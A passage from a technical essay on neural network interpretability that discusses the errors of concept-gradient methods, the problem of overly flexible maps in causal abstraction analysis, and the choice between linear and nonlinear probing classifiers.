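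The experiments in *Navigating Neural Space* cover only linear classifiers, but a calculation shows that nonlinear ones can have the same fault. Suppose the disturbance in the example varies continuously, with a variance of 4 in each coordinate, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. If both are Gaussian and the two sets are equally large, the best possible classifier computes the log-odds

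δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant,

where δ = (1, 0) is the shift caused by the concept and Σ is the covariance of the disturbance and noise together. Its gradient, Σ⁻¹δ, is a multiple of (4.1, −4) at every point, about 44 degrees from the concept's true direction.

Since no classifier can do better, a neural network trained on enough examples would approach the same function and have nearly the same gradient. It would reach 87% accuracy, compared with 60% for the true direction. If we rescale the log-odds so that adding the concept raises them by one unit, the concept gradient for the output h₁ + h₂ is about 0.01, while the correct value is 1.

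The direction of the concept density's gradient depends on the kernel's width. A very wide kernel gives the difference of averages, which avoids the distractor. If the examples form two long parallel bands, as they do here when the noise is small, a narrow kernel gives a gradient that points from one band to the other, along (1, −1). An analyst who chooses the width by accuracy could therefore get the worse direction.

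Researchers could measure how large these errors are in trained networks by repeating the paired-image test with nonlinear predictors. They would add the concept to an image, measure how much a class output changes, and compare this with the change that the concept gradient predicts. The test would also work with labels that follow from the class, because it checks the effect of the concept rather than the accuracy of the labels.

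### What unrestricted maps can find

Interventions inside the network are less conclusive if a flexible model defines them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher fits a reversible map that translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value for another input, translate the result back into activations and check how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

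Most studies restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
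- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that each input has its own activations, shows why flexibility is a problem. If it holds, the activations identify the input completely, so a complicated enough map can assign them whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. It can also send each altered combination of values to activations that give the required output. The map is then performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The same applies to concept classifiers, because any concept is a function of the input and a flexible enough classifier can compute it from the activations.

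The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Among the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to name the recipient. Yet nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and did so perfectly even when the models' weights were random. For the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

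In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, with the vectors either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggested where the network stored the intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

These maps worked on new test sentences when the names had appeared in training, so ordinary held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem. They failed on sentences with names that were absent from training. Testing on unseen names corresponds to holding out whole classes. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central part in such analyses. Their results make the linear explanation look more plausible in the sentence task, but they say they cannot justify that intuition formally, and they do not claim that linear maps are always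 right.

### The case for flexible classifiers

Restricting the classifier to linear functions has a cost of its own. A network computes nonlinear functions, so its later layers can use information that no linear classifier could read from an earlier one. For the stripes square, they could compute

|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|,

which is 2 for tigers and zebras and −2 for lions and cows. Four ReLU units are enough, because each absolute value is the sum of two of them. A class output could then depend entirely on stripes, while a linear classifier at the earlier layer would never exceed 75% accuracy. An analyst who trusted only the linear classifier would miss a concept that controls the output.

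Hewitt and Liang found a possible case of this in ELMo. Even after tuning for selectivity, the best neural network predicted grammatical dependencies more accurately than the best bilinear classifier (92.8% against 91.0%). They infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the neural network was less selective (3.0 against 7.9), so part of its gain may still come from memorisation.

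A reasonable limit is to give the classifier no more power than the layers that follow. This would permit a nonlinear concept predictor at an earlier layer, where Bai and colleagues obtained the best results in their preprint, but not at the last hidden layer, where only a linear function and the conversion to probabilities remain. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR with TCAV at the last hidden layer, so their kernel classifiers could detect arrangements that the networks could not use, apart from combinations of the class outputs.

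Even at an earlier layer, this limit shows only what the rest of the network could compute, not what it does compute with its actual weights, so a nonlinear classifier still needs a test that changes the concept in the input.
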